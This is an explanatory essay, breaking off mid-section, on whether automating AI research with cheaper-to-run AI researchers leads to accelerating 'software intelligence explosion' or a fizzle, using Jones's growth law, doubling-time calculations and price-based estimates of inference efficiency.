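# AI research that makes AI cheaper to run: whether the growing automated workforce speeds up progress or stalls

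## How cheaper AI becomes a larger research workforce

AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next generation. The systems write code, summarise research papers and generate training data, while people choose the questions and judge the results. Suppose an AI system could do the whole job, from forming a research question to running the experiment and interpreting the results. The size of a company's research workforce would then depend on how many copies of the AI its chips could run at once, rather than on hiring.

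A company can run more AI researchers (AI systems that do research, as opposed to the people who do it now) without buying more chips. Engineers regularly find ways to get the same work out of an AI system with less computation, and finding them is itself AI research. So AI researchers improve AI software, the same chips then run more AI researchers, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. This loop doesn't need new hardware, so the common argument that AI progress will stay gradual because hardware takes years to design and build doesn't apply to it.

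The loop could speed up or slow down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research nonprofit, uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The other outcome is a "fizzle", in which progress continues but each round of improvement takes longer than the last. The fixed stock is a cautious simplification, since companies keep buying chips and extra chips would add automated researchers.

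### Training a model and running it

The language model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers using an enormous quantity of text and practice problems until the model performs well. A company pays for training once per model, at great expense. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less per word, but the company pays for every word the model produces. "Software" here means everything that affects the result apart from the chips: the network's design, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools and instructions that surround the finished model.

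Software efficiency is the amount of AI output of a fixed quality that a unit of computing power yields, excluding gains from better chips. It includes training efficiency, which rises when a model of a given ability takes less computation to create, and inference efficiency, which rises when the model takes less computation to run. The feedback loop depends on inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run.

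Most of the measurements concern training efficiency. The research institute Epoch AI concedes in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that its data on training image-recognition systems do not exactly match what the loop requires. Forethought expects training and running efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates. This is reasonable because a smaller network that does the same job takes less compute both to train and to run. But some improvements affect only one of the two. Compressing a finished model, for example, reduces the compute needed to run it but not the compute needed to train it.

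### A thousand researchers become ten thousand

In an example with invented numbers, a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, each about as productive as a good human one. One of them finds a way to produce the same output with a tenth of the computation. The company installs the new software and now runs 10,000 researchers on the same chips, though no individual researcher is more capable than before.

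For the purpose of counting researchers, then, a tenfold gain in inference efficiency is worth ten times as many chips. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built this equivalence into an influential simulation of AI automating its own development: doubling the quality of the software has the same effect there as doubling the physical computing power. Epoch AI writes the relation as a product. If AI does all the research, then

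E = c × A

where E is research effort (the amount of research work done per unit of time), c is the computing power available for running AI researchers, and A is software efficiency. Hold c fixed, and effort rises in step with efficiency.

Ten times the research effort does not necessarily bring ten times the discoveries. Human teams duplicate one another's work, and some steps have to wait for others, so doubling a research staff less than doubles its output. Adding copies of a single model may bring even less than adding people. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that today's AI agents are many instances of the same training, and that a loop fed by its own output without fresh variety would converge on the same few ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This analogy doesn't measure the effect, but it points to a real gap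 in the arithmetic, because nobody yet knows how many different researchers 10,000 copies amount to.

The company could instead keep 1,000 researchers and run each one ten times faster. This would avoid some of the duplication, since one fast researcher can build on its last result. Either way, the researchers also need chips for their experiments, and cheaper inference does not automatically make experiments cheaper.

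### A cheaper model and a better one

The AI's capability did not change in the example. Capability is the set of tasks a model can do, regardless of cost. Forethought illustrates the difference between capability and cost with two OpenAI models that followed GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly offered similar performance at lower cost, while GPT-4 could do more. Developers were much more excited by GPT-4, which Forethought takes as a sign that new capabilities have contributed more to AI's usefulness than falling costs have.

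A company can use a gain in training efficiency to build a larger and more capable model, but that model takes more computation to run. In a blog post on the draft of his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that a model three times larger takes roughly ten times as much computation to train, since larger models also train on more data. The computation needed to run a model rises roughly in line with its size. A company that uses a tenfold training gain to build a bigger model therefore gets a better AI researcher that needs around three times as much computation per word, so the same chips can run only about a third as many copies. Research speeds up only if each copy is more than three times as useful as before.

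For simplicity, Forethought expresses capability gains in terms of efficiency. A capability gain counts as one "doubling" of software if it raises the AI's total output of thought as much as a doubling of efficiency would have. This works only where more copies can substitute for better ones. If a model cannot tell a promising research question from a dead end, a million copies of it may not be able to either, and making them cheaper to run would not help. Most formal treatments of the loop deal with efficiency, which is easier to measure than capability, and they describe what happens once AI is already good enough to do the research.

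### If the first AI researchers are expensive

Davidson distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing the work.

In 2023 the second condition looked easy to meet. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so a company that finished a training run could use the same chips to run very many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of chips for running AI rarely held automation back. He expected AI that matches human professionals at essentially every mental task to multiply the effort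 going into AI software more than tenfold, and this was his main reason for thinking that vastly superhuman AI would follow in less than a year.

Developers have since built models that do better when they spend more computation on each problem, and the first AI to match a human researcher may need a great deal of computation per problem. Forethought considers the case in which an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand human experts, a useful but modest addition to the world's AI researchers.

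The loop matters far more if copies are expensive to run at first. If they are cheap from the start, research effort jumps on the day the AI becomes good enough, and progress would be fast for a while even if the loop later stalled. If they are expensive, there is no such jump, and going from the equivalent of a few thousand experts to a few million takes a thousandfold gain in inference efficiency, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every six months, Forethought's central guess for the recent pace, that would take five years. An accelerating loop could shorten that time sharply, while one that stalled would add little to the progress from human researchers and new chips.

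### From Good's argument to the present one

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good was hopeful about this and began the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

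Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own thinking processes. He debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky compared the process to using the interest from bonds to buy more bonds, which makes the income compound, instead of spending the interest and receiving the same sum every year. He argued that human brains had stayed roughly constant while they produced science and technology, whereas a self-improving AI would use its gains to improve itself further.

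Yudkowsky did not think reinvestment was enough, though. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run quickly. A compiler can process its own code and come out, say, 50% faster. A second pass yields nothing, because the first pass already made every improvement the compiler can make. He expected a self-improving AI either to level off like this or to improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of conditions leading to anything in between.

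Hanson based his doubts on the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who spent the 1960s building computer tools to help his team build better ones. The team produced hypertext and networked computing years ahead of everyone else, but it never became radically productive and broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A workforce of AI researchers partly addresses this objection, since a million copies would be a large community, though not the varied one he had in mind.

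Later work shifted from modeling one mind that rewrites itself to modeling a growing workforce, which is easier to put into equations. Davidson's 2023 report brought in the tools economists use to study research and growth, and measured progress in "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by software quality. Epoch AI credits Davidson with the term "software singularity" for runaway growth on fixed hardware, and credits the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra with the paired labels "foom" and "fizzle", though Hanson and Yudkowsky were both already using "foom" in 2008.

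### The step Good left out

Good's "unquestionably" assumes that improvements won't become harder to find. If they do, progress may slow even if every generation of machines designs a better successor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence and argues that full automation of AI research is not sufficient for an explosion if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something it cannot produce. Economists have found that ideas do get harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken an ever larger research effort.

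Even when AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next gain. Suppose the company with 1,000 AI researchers took a year to find its first tenfold gain, which is 1,000 researcher-years of work, and that each gain arrives all at once. If each further gain takes 30 times as much work as the last, the resulting 10,000 researchers need three years to find the second, and the 100,000 who come after them need nine years to find the third. If each gain takes only four times as much work as the last, the second takes about five months and the third about two.

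Three measurements are needed to tell which case real AI research resembles. The first is how fast software efficiency has grown, ideally inference efficiency at a fixed quality of output. The second is how fast research effort grew over the same years, because a doubling of efficiency is much less encouraging if it took ten times as many researchers. The third is the share of research that AI can do, since extra copies speed up only that share and people set the pace of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues name three closely similar quantities as the largest unknowns that AI companies could help to settle by publishing data: the growth of efficiency inside the companies, the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI for research, and the fraction of technical advances that AI produces.

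## The growth model that separates acceleration from slowdown

In the example of the company with 1,000 AI researchers, progress speeds up if each tenfold gain takes less than ten times as much work as the last. Economists use an equation to make the same comparison for gains of any size, and most quantitative work on the loop starts from it.

### The law of motion

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the economy grew at a roughly constant rate. Many growth models struggle to explain that pattern, and Forethought counts it in favour of the kind of model Jones proposed. Epoch AI writes the law for software as

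(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. It equals the increase in A per unit of time, dA/dt, divided by the current level of A. If A goes from 100 to 103 in a month, the growth rate is 3% a month. On the right, E is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the research staff doubles the rate of progress at λ = 1, but makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast at λ = 0.6. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and say they know of no good evidence for any particular value.

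The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same staff can produce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

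Without feedback, the law predicts a slowdown. If the staff never grows and β = 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year, say from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, so its annual growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. For the growth rate to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means efficiency has to grow λ/β times as fast as effort. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. If a field doubles its effort every two years and r is 1.5, efficiency doubles one and a half times in those two years. The field's total past effort also doubles every two years, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

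Researchers can use this relation to estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. But this gives them only the ratio of λ to β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 has the same r as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, and the two would behave differently once AI took over the research.

### When AI does all the research

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort is then E = cA, the earlier product of computing power and efficiency. Putting cA in place of E gives

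(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c stay the same, the growth rate changes only with A^(λ−β). Rising efficiency supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also makes the next gain harder to find, which subtracts β. As A rises, the growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. It stays constant when λ = β, which is the same as r = 1.

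A one-off purchase of chips does not change whether a company's progress accelerates or slows down. Doubling the number of chips makes the whole process run 2^λ times as fast in either case.

By the same formula, going from 2A to 4A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as going from A to 2A. Papers define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which equals 1 at the same threshold as λ/β but is generally a different number.

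### Doubling times on either side of the threshold

The arithmetic is simplest at β = 1, because r then equals λ (and Ord's exponent). At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next three take about 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. Times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on add up to 2. Here the total is 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the length of the first doubling, so infinitely many doublings take a little under four years.

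Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects efficiency to become infinite. He takes the infinity to mean that some effect missing from the equation must take over before the predicted date. The equation can still describe much of the earlier path.

At r = 1, every doubling takes as long as the first. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2^0.2 (about 1.15) times as long as the one before. The table gives the time to reach three levels of efficiency, calculated from the formula with β = 1 and, as before, a first doubling of six months. A shorter first doubling would reduce every time in the table proportionally.

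| r | Each doubling compared with the last | 5 doublings (32 times) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 40 months | 10 years | 50 years |

The three rows are close for the first few doublings. The first doubling takes six months in all three cases, and the second takes between 5.2 and 6.9 months. Measurements of AI efficiency are rough, so an observer could easily fail to tell acceleration from slowdown until efficiency had risen by a large factor.

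The r = 1.2 row assumes β = 1 and therefore λ = 1.2, but users of Jones's law normally cap λ at 1. A value above 1 would mean that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.2, then β is 0.83, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 9 times as long as the first. If λ is 0.6 with the same r, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, the series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling, and efficiency has to rise about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles. The ratio of λ to β therefore determines whether progress accelerates, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them.

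Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if r stayed at earlier researchers' central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With r = 1.2, β = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, reaching that speed takes about three and a half years. Reaching it in eighteen months requires a higher r or a faster start. A faster start is plausible because full automation could suddenly increase research effort, but this is a separate assumption from r being above 1.

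### A fizzle is not a stop

At r = 0.8 and β = 1, efficiency still increases as the fifth power of time. A fixed human staff facing the same β would raise it only linearly, so the loop greatly speeds up progress even when the growth rate is falling. The power is 1/(1 − r), which is 10 at r = 0.9 and 1,000 at r = 0.999. Just below the threshold of r = 1, growth is almost exponential for a very long time.

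A fizzle could also begin with very fast progress. Suppose full automation has cut the first doubling to one month. At r = 0.8 and β = 1, efficiency then rises about 170-fold in the first year, 12-fold in the second and 5-fold in the third. Forethought does a similar calculation for r = 0.7, with numbers that imply λ = 1. The first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency therefore rises about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought's very rough guess in 2025 was that leading AI systems were improving at a similar yearly rate with the help of new hardware and rising budgets.

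How much warning society gets may depend less on whether r is 0.9 or 1.1 than on how long the first doubling takes, because being above or below the threshold affects progress much more in the third year than in the first.

### People working alongside AI

The derivation above has AI doing all the research. For some time, though, people and AI systems will share it, and the same law can cover that case. The result here is an original calculation from the equation rather than a published finding. Let a fixed staff of people supply effort H and let AI supply cA, so that

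E = H + cA

A 1% rise in efficiency no longer raises total effort by 1%. It raises only the AI part. If AI supplies half of the effort, the total goes up by half a percent. Write s for AI's share of the effort, cA/(H + cA). A 1% rise in A then changes the growth rate by about λs − β percent, and progress accelerates only if

r × s > 1

At r = 1.2, AI's share of the research has to exceed 1/1.2, or 83%, which means AI must do more than five times as much research as people do. The share has to exceed 95% at r = 1.05 and 50% at r = 2. If r is below 1, no share is enough.

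So even when r is above 1, progress can slow for a long time before it accelerates. Suppose r is 1.2, β = 1, and AI starts by supplying as much effort as the human staff. With staff and chips fixed, the growth rate falls by about a quarter before it starts to rise. If AI starts with only a tenth as much effort as the staff, the growth rate falls by about 85%, and efficiency has to rise fiftyfold before the growth rate starts to rise. Real companies would avoid much of this slowdown because they hire people and buy chips, and better models take over work that people used to do.

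The share in this condition is a share of useful research effort. A company whose AI writes 83% of its code has not necessarily reached the threshold, since writing code is only one part of research and the rest may be harder to hand over. Adding H and cA also assumes that AI can take over work from people wherever it has spare capacity. In Tadepalli's model, where research consists of many different tasks, the simple sum holds only if the share of tasks that AI can perform is at least as large as its share of total effort. An AI workforce that supplies 83% of the effort would need to be able to do at least 83% of the tasks. Otherwise the tasks that only people can do limit the total.

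### More chips every year

The fixed stock of chips is the other simplification that is easy to relax, again by original calculation. Let the computing power for running AI researchers grow at a steady rate n, and let g be the growth rate of efficiency. Effort is the product of the two, so it grows at n + g. Steady progress requires efficiency to grow r times as fast as effort:

g = r(n + g), which gives g = n × r/(1 − r)

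At r = 0.8, efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as the chips. If the chips double once a year, efficiency doubles every three months. At r = 0.5, efficiency eventually grows at the same rate as the chips. So a loop that would slow down on fixed hardware can sustain very rapid exponential progress as long as the hardware keeps growing.

Progress speeds up if it starts below the settled rate and slows down if it starts above it. Suppose that r is 0.8, the number of chips doubles every year, and efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research. The settled rate is a doubling every three months, so progress would accelerate for several years even though r is below 1. An observer therefore couldn't conclude from the acceleration alone that r is above 1. They would need to separate out the effect of the new chips, or watch what happened when the company stopped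 adding them.

When r = 1, the growth rate is proportional to c^λ. If the chip supply grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and efficiency grows as an exponential of an exponential, though it stays finite at every date. When r > 1, the loop accelerates even without new chips, and adding chips makes the acceleration happen sooner.

### Does r stay the same?

All these results treat λ and β as constants. Forethought defends a constant r partly with a theoretical argument. If a field has many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, each doubling of total work solves about the same number of new problems. If each solution improves software by some percentage, each doubling of work then produces about the same number of doublings of efficiency.

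Forethought also supports the formula with evidence from other industries. Over several decades, the cost of transistors and solar panels has fallen by a fairly regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This is only an analogy, because the pattern relates cost to the amount produced and is usually attributed to learning on the job, although research spending on both technologies also rose exponentially. Forethought acknowledges that most of its support for the formula is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake in the formula could overturn its whole analysis.

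Even if r was constant while people did the research, it might change when AI does it. The exponent β depends mostly on the supply of ideas, but λ depends on who is looking for them. If copies of one model repeat one another's work more than human colleagues do, λ falls, and so does r. A field with λ = 1 and r = 1.5 would have r = 0.9 if λ dropped to 0.6. Running each copy faster would offset some of this, and Davidson and Houlden apply the penalty for duplication only to extra copies, not to extra speed.

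Ord questions the form of the equation. Under Jones's law, any growth that keeps accelerating on fixed chips reaches infinity at a finite date, and he shows that this result comes from using a power of A. Suppose instead that the number of AI researchers is A and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's discoveries. Efficiency then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which never reaches infinity. He gives the example of growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone who assumed Jones's law would take these figures as a sign that efficiency will become infinite at a finite date, but if the pattern continued, efficiency would stay finite forever.

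He concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited range without strong assumptions about the equation. This is right about the mathematical infinity, but it is a weaker objection in practice, because an r measured well above 1 would still be evidence that progress will accelerate over the range that matters first. An r measured at 1.05 or 0.95 would be little evidence either way.

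### How far and how fast the loop can go

The equation has no ceiling, but real software must have one, since no program could make a pocket calculator match a human expert. Davidson and Houlden let r fall by a fixed amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and growth slows from then on. An r slightly above 1 therefore produces only a short period of acceleration unless the ceiling is very far away.

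The equation also treats each small discovery as instantly enlarging the workforce. In practice a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and deploy it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he shows that efficiency can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, and each generation improves efficiency by a fixed percentage, growth settles into a steady exponential, which could still be very steep.

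This limit could take effect early. In the r = 1.2 row of the table, the sixth doubling takes only three months, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can already take three months or more. After that, the loop would depend on shorter training runs or on improvements that don't need a new run, such as further training of an existing model or better tools around it. Companies already make both kinds of improvement, but Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far these can go.

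### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Jones's law measures research effort as a single number. Tadepalli objects that this lets enough poor researchers match any good one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The law implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' model has separate variables for the AI's ability and the number of copies, but it multiplies them, so enough copies still make up for any lack of ability.

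How much the objection matters depends on what A stands for. If AI can already do every research task and A measures only how cheaply it runs, the model compares a workforce with a larger one of the same quality, so it does not have to assume that many weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. The objection applies fully when analysts convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies, as Forethought and Davidson and Houlden do to arrive at a broader r. It also applies to using the model before AI can do the whole job. Tadepalli proposes modeling the separate tasks that make up research, so that cheap copies do not help with tasks AI cannot do.

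However, Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. AI researchers could also work on becoming more able, and presumably would whenever that was more productive, so the efficiency model is roughly a lower bound on progress.

### Experiments

The equation E = cA also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Epoch AI warns that its model overstates the case for runaway growth if better software does not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. Researchers disagree about how far extra thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes easy replacement one of its conditions for an intelligence explosion.

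Davidson and Houlden assume an intermediate case in which half of software progress comes from research labour and half from a fixed supply of experiments. This halves the exponent on labour, and so halves the returns, r. Their middle estimate of r after this adjustment is 1.2, which corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4 in Jones's original law.

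## How fast AI software gets cheaper to run

An estimate of r is only as accurate as the figure it uses for the growth of software efficiency. Outsiders can't measure that growth directly because AI companies publish little about how much computation their models use. Researchers instead infer it from the prices companies charge for running models and the computation used to train them.

### The price of a fixed test score

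The most relevant measurement for the loop comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper tracks how the price of reaching a given test score changed over time, mainly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Companies sell access to their models by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. The team collected token prices for April 2024 to late 2025 from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on the test. This gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of the price from the model's score and the date. The date term shows how fast the price falls among models with the same score.

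A price can fall because software improves, chips get cheaper, or sellers accept smaller profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models and sell access, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the chips. They also dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would have no reason to choose it. Across the remaining 35 prices, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year.

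They then removed the effect of better chips by assuming that the hardware cost of a given computation falls by 30% a year. They multiplied 4.6 by 0.7 to get 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. But the source they cite for chips reports about 30% more performance per dollar each year, which makes a given computation only 23% cheaper. Correcting this gives about 3.5, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

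### Log points

In his model, Tadepalli writes the factor of 3.2 as 1.17 log points a year. Growth in log points is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so one log point is growth by a factor of about 2.72, and 1.17 log points is growth by a factor of 3.22. Log points can be added across years, so two years at this rate give 2.34 log points, or about a tenfold gain. A small change in log points is close to the fractional change, so 0.05 log points is about 5%.

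The unit makes growth rates easy to compare and suits r, which is a ratio of two such rates. Dividing 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, by the growth rate gives the doubling time, here about seven months.

A seven-month doubling time is slightly longer than the six months that Forethought guessed. At that rate, the thousandfold gain that the first, expensive AI researchers might need would take just under six years instead of five.

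### How solid is the threefold figure?

The result depends heavily on which models are counted. If the calculation includes all the open-weight models, even those that earlier models had beaten, the price on GPQA Diamond falls only 1.2-fold a year. After adjusting for chips, the factor is 0.85, which would mean that the computation needed for a given score rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed or skills the test doesn't cover. Leaving out the beaten models is reasonable for studying the loop, because a company choosing a model to do its own research would pick an efficient one. But the estimate then rests on 35 prices from about a year and a half.

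On a mock version of a mathematics competition, the same method gives a 3.3-fold gain a year, excluding gains from hardware. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering problems, resembles AI research more than a science quiz does, but the data for it include almost no open-weight models and only 13 prices that pass the filter. The interval for the yearly fall in price is a factor of 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no progress.

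The rate also depends on the score. Among all models, open and closed, the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A thousandfold price drop takes about two years at the first rate and thirteen at the second. Both rates include the effects of cheaper chips and shrinking profits, but the gap between them is too wide for those effects to explain easily. The first AI able to do research would presumably score at the top of whatever scale measures it, where the price has fallen fastest, so the 3.2 figure could be too low for the early part of the loop.

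Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues' figure is too high. They compare it with an experiment on the energy that AI models use, which found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with the hardware held constant. If that is the total for the two years, it is about 1.8-fold a year, much closer to the rate for the lowest scores. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier write-up by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, gave a range of 3 to 10 and described the work as in progress.

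### A price is not a cost, and a token is not a task

Other price measurements give far larger numbers. Epoch AI tracked the lowest token price at which a customer could match the performance of particular models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or comparisons). The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the performance levels tracked, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

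The top of that range rests on very little data. In May 2024, matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions cost $7.50 per million tokens. By December, Phi 4, a small model, matched it for $0.12. The price decline of nearly 900-fold a year is extrapolated from a line fitted to only four models over those seven months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest drops are recent and may not persist.

Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a task. Newer models often work through a problem at length before answering, so they use many more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. Their data also start a year later, missing any unusually fast price falls in the first months of the market, and include many more models per benchmark.

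Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures prices across the whole market instead of those of the cheapest models. He matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores, and found that the price of a given capability fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026. Individual models' prices fell by only 0.07, because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. The price of a given capability fell because better models arrived at similar prices. Zhu's index of that price didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

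Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds similarly slow price declines within market tiers. Token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, declines of 0.63 and 0.45 log points a year.

Zhu also multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it needs to finish a fixed set of test tasks. On this measure he could not establish any fall in price at constant quality, but this doesn't show that tasks stopped getting cheaper. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in a dataset that Emberson and Roodman (2026) released. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a task at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu acknowledges that his data can't test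 this estimate.

List prices differ from what large customers pay, and differ even more from what a company pays to run its own model, which is the cost that matters for the loop. Zhu's data leave out discounts, so he can't tell whether actual prices fell faster than list prices. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among closed models with middling scores but not among open ones, and they suspect competition caused it. A company that lowers prices by cutting its profit margin can't run any more AI researchers on the same chips as a result.

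Training on the test questions can also distort these estimates. A cheap new model that has seen the questions looks more capable than it is, so the price of capability seems to fall faster than it does. Zhu checked the benchmarks that anchor his scale and found patterns consistent with training on the questions in six of the nine he could test. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under two of his three statistical methods it reduced the estimated rate of price decline by 0.40 to 0.51 log points a year, a reduction as large as his main estimate. Gundlach and colleagues also rely on public benchmarks, so their estimates could have the same problem.

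### Paying for cheap running with expensive training

Even a perfect measure of running costs would combine gains from new ideas with gains from using more computation in training. Developers can use that extra computation for distillation, for instance, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, or to train a small model for much longer than would be economical if training cost were the only concern. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training computation can cut the computation needed to run the model roughly tenfold.

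*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, accepts the threefold figure for inference but attributes most of it to distillation. If so, part of the fall in running costs depended on training runs whose computation grew about 4.5-fold a year. A company going through the loop on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth, and any chips it used for more training would be unavailable for running AI researchers. Gundlach and colleagues' hardware adjustment doesn't correct for this, because it covers the price of computation and not the amount used in training. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the 3.2-fold figure would remain without this growth in training.

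### Estimates from training

The older estimates measure the computation used in training directly instead of inferring it from prices. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and, as Tadepalli reports, found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is about a 2.7-fold gain a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. An earlier study of image-recognition models found a halving every nine months. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues found that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is 2.5-fold a year, or a halving about every nine months.

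These rates are very close to the 3.2 for inference, and Tadepalli takes this as agreement between two ways of measuring the same progress. According to the forum post, the match is a coincidence. The post compares the results of Ho and Gundlach with a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Its argument is that the two training figures are misleading for different reasons and that the inference figure measures something else.

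*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a technical reason to doubt Forethought's expectation that training and inference efficiency improve at roughly the same rate. A better training method can act as if the network were larger, or as if it had seen more data. Only the gain in effective network size directly allows a smaller, cheaper network to do the same job. According to the paper, which uses Ho and colleagues' figures, that gain is about a tenth of the gain in effective data, and about a tenth of the growth in inference efficiency that Epoch AI's prices imply. So most of the measured training gain wouldn't directly make a model cheaper to run. A developer could convert it by training a smaller network for longer, but that would use up some of the training gain.

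In a second paper, Gundlach's group retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run, which matters if computing power for experiments is limited. The remaining factor amounts to 0.09 log points a year, far below the other training estimates.

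### Why the figures disagree

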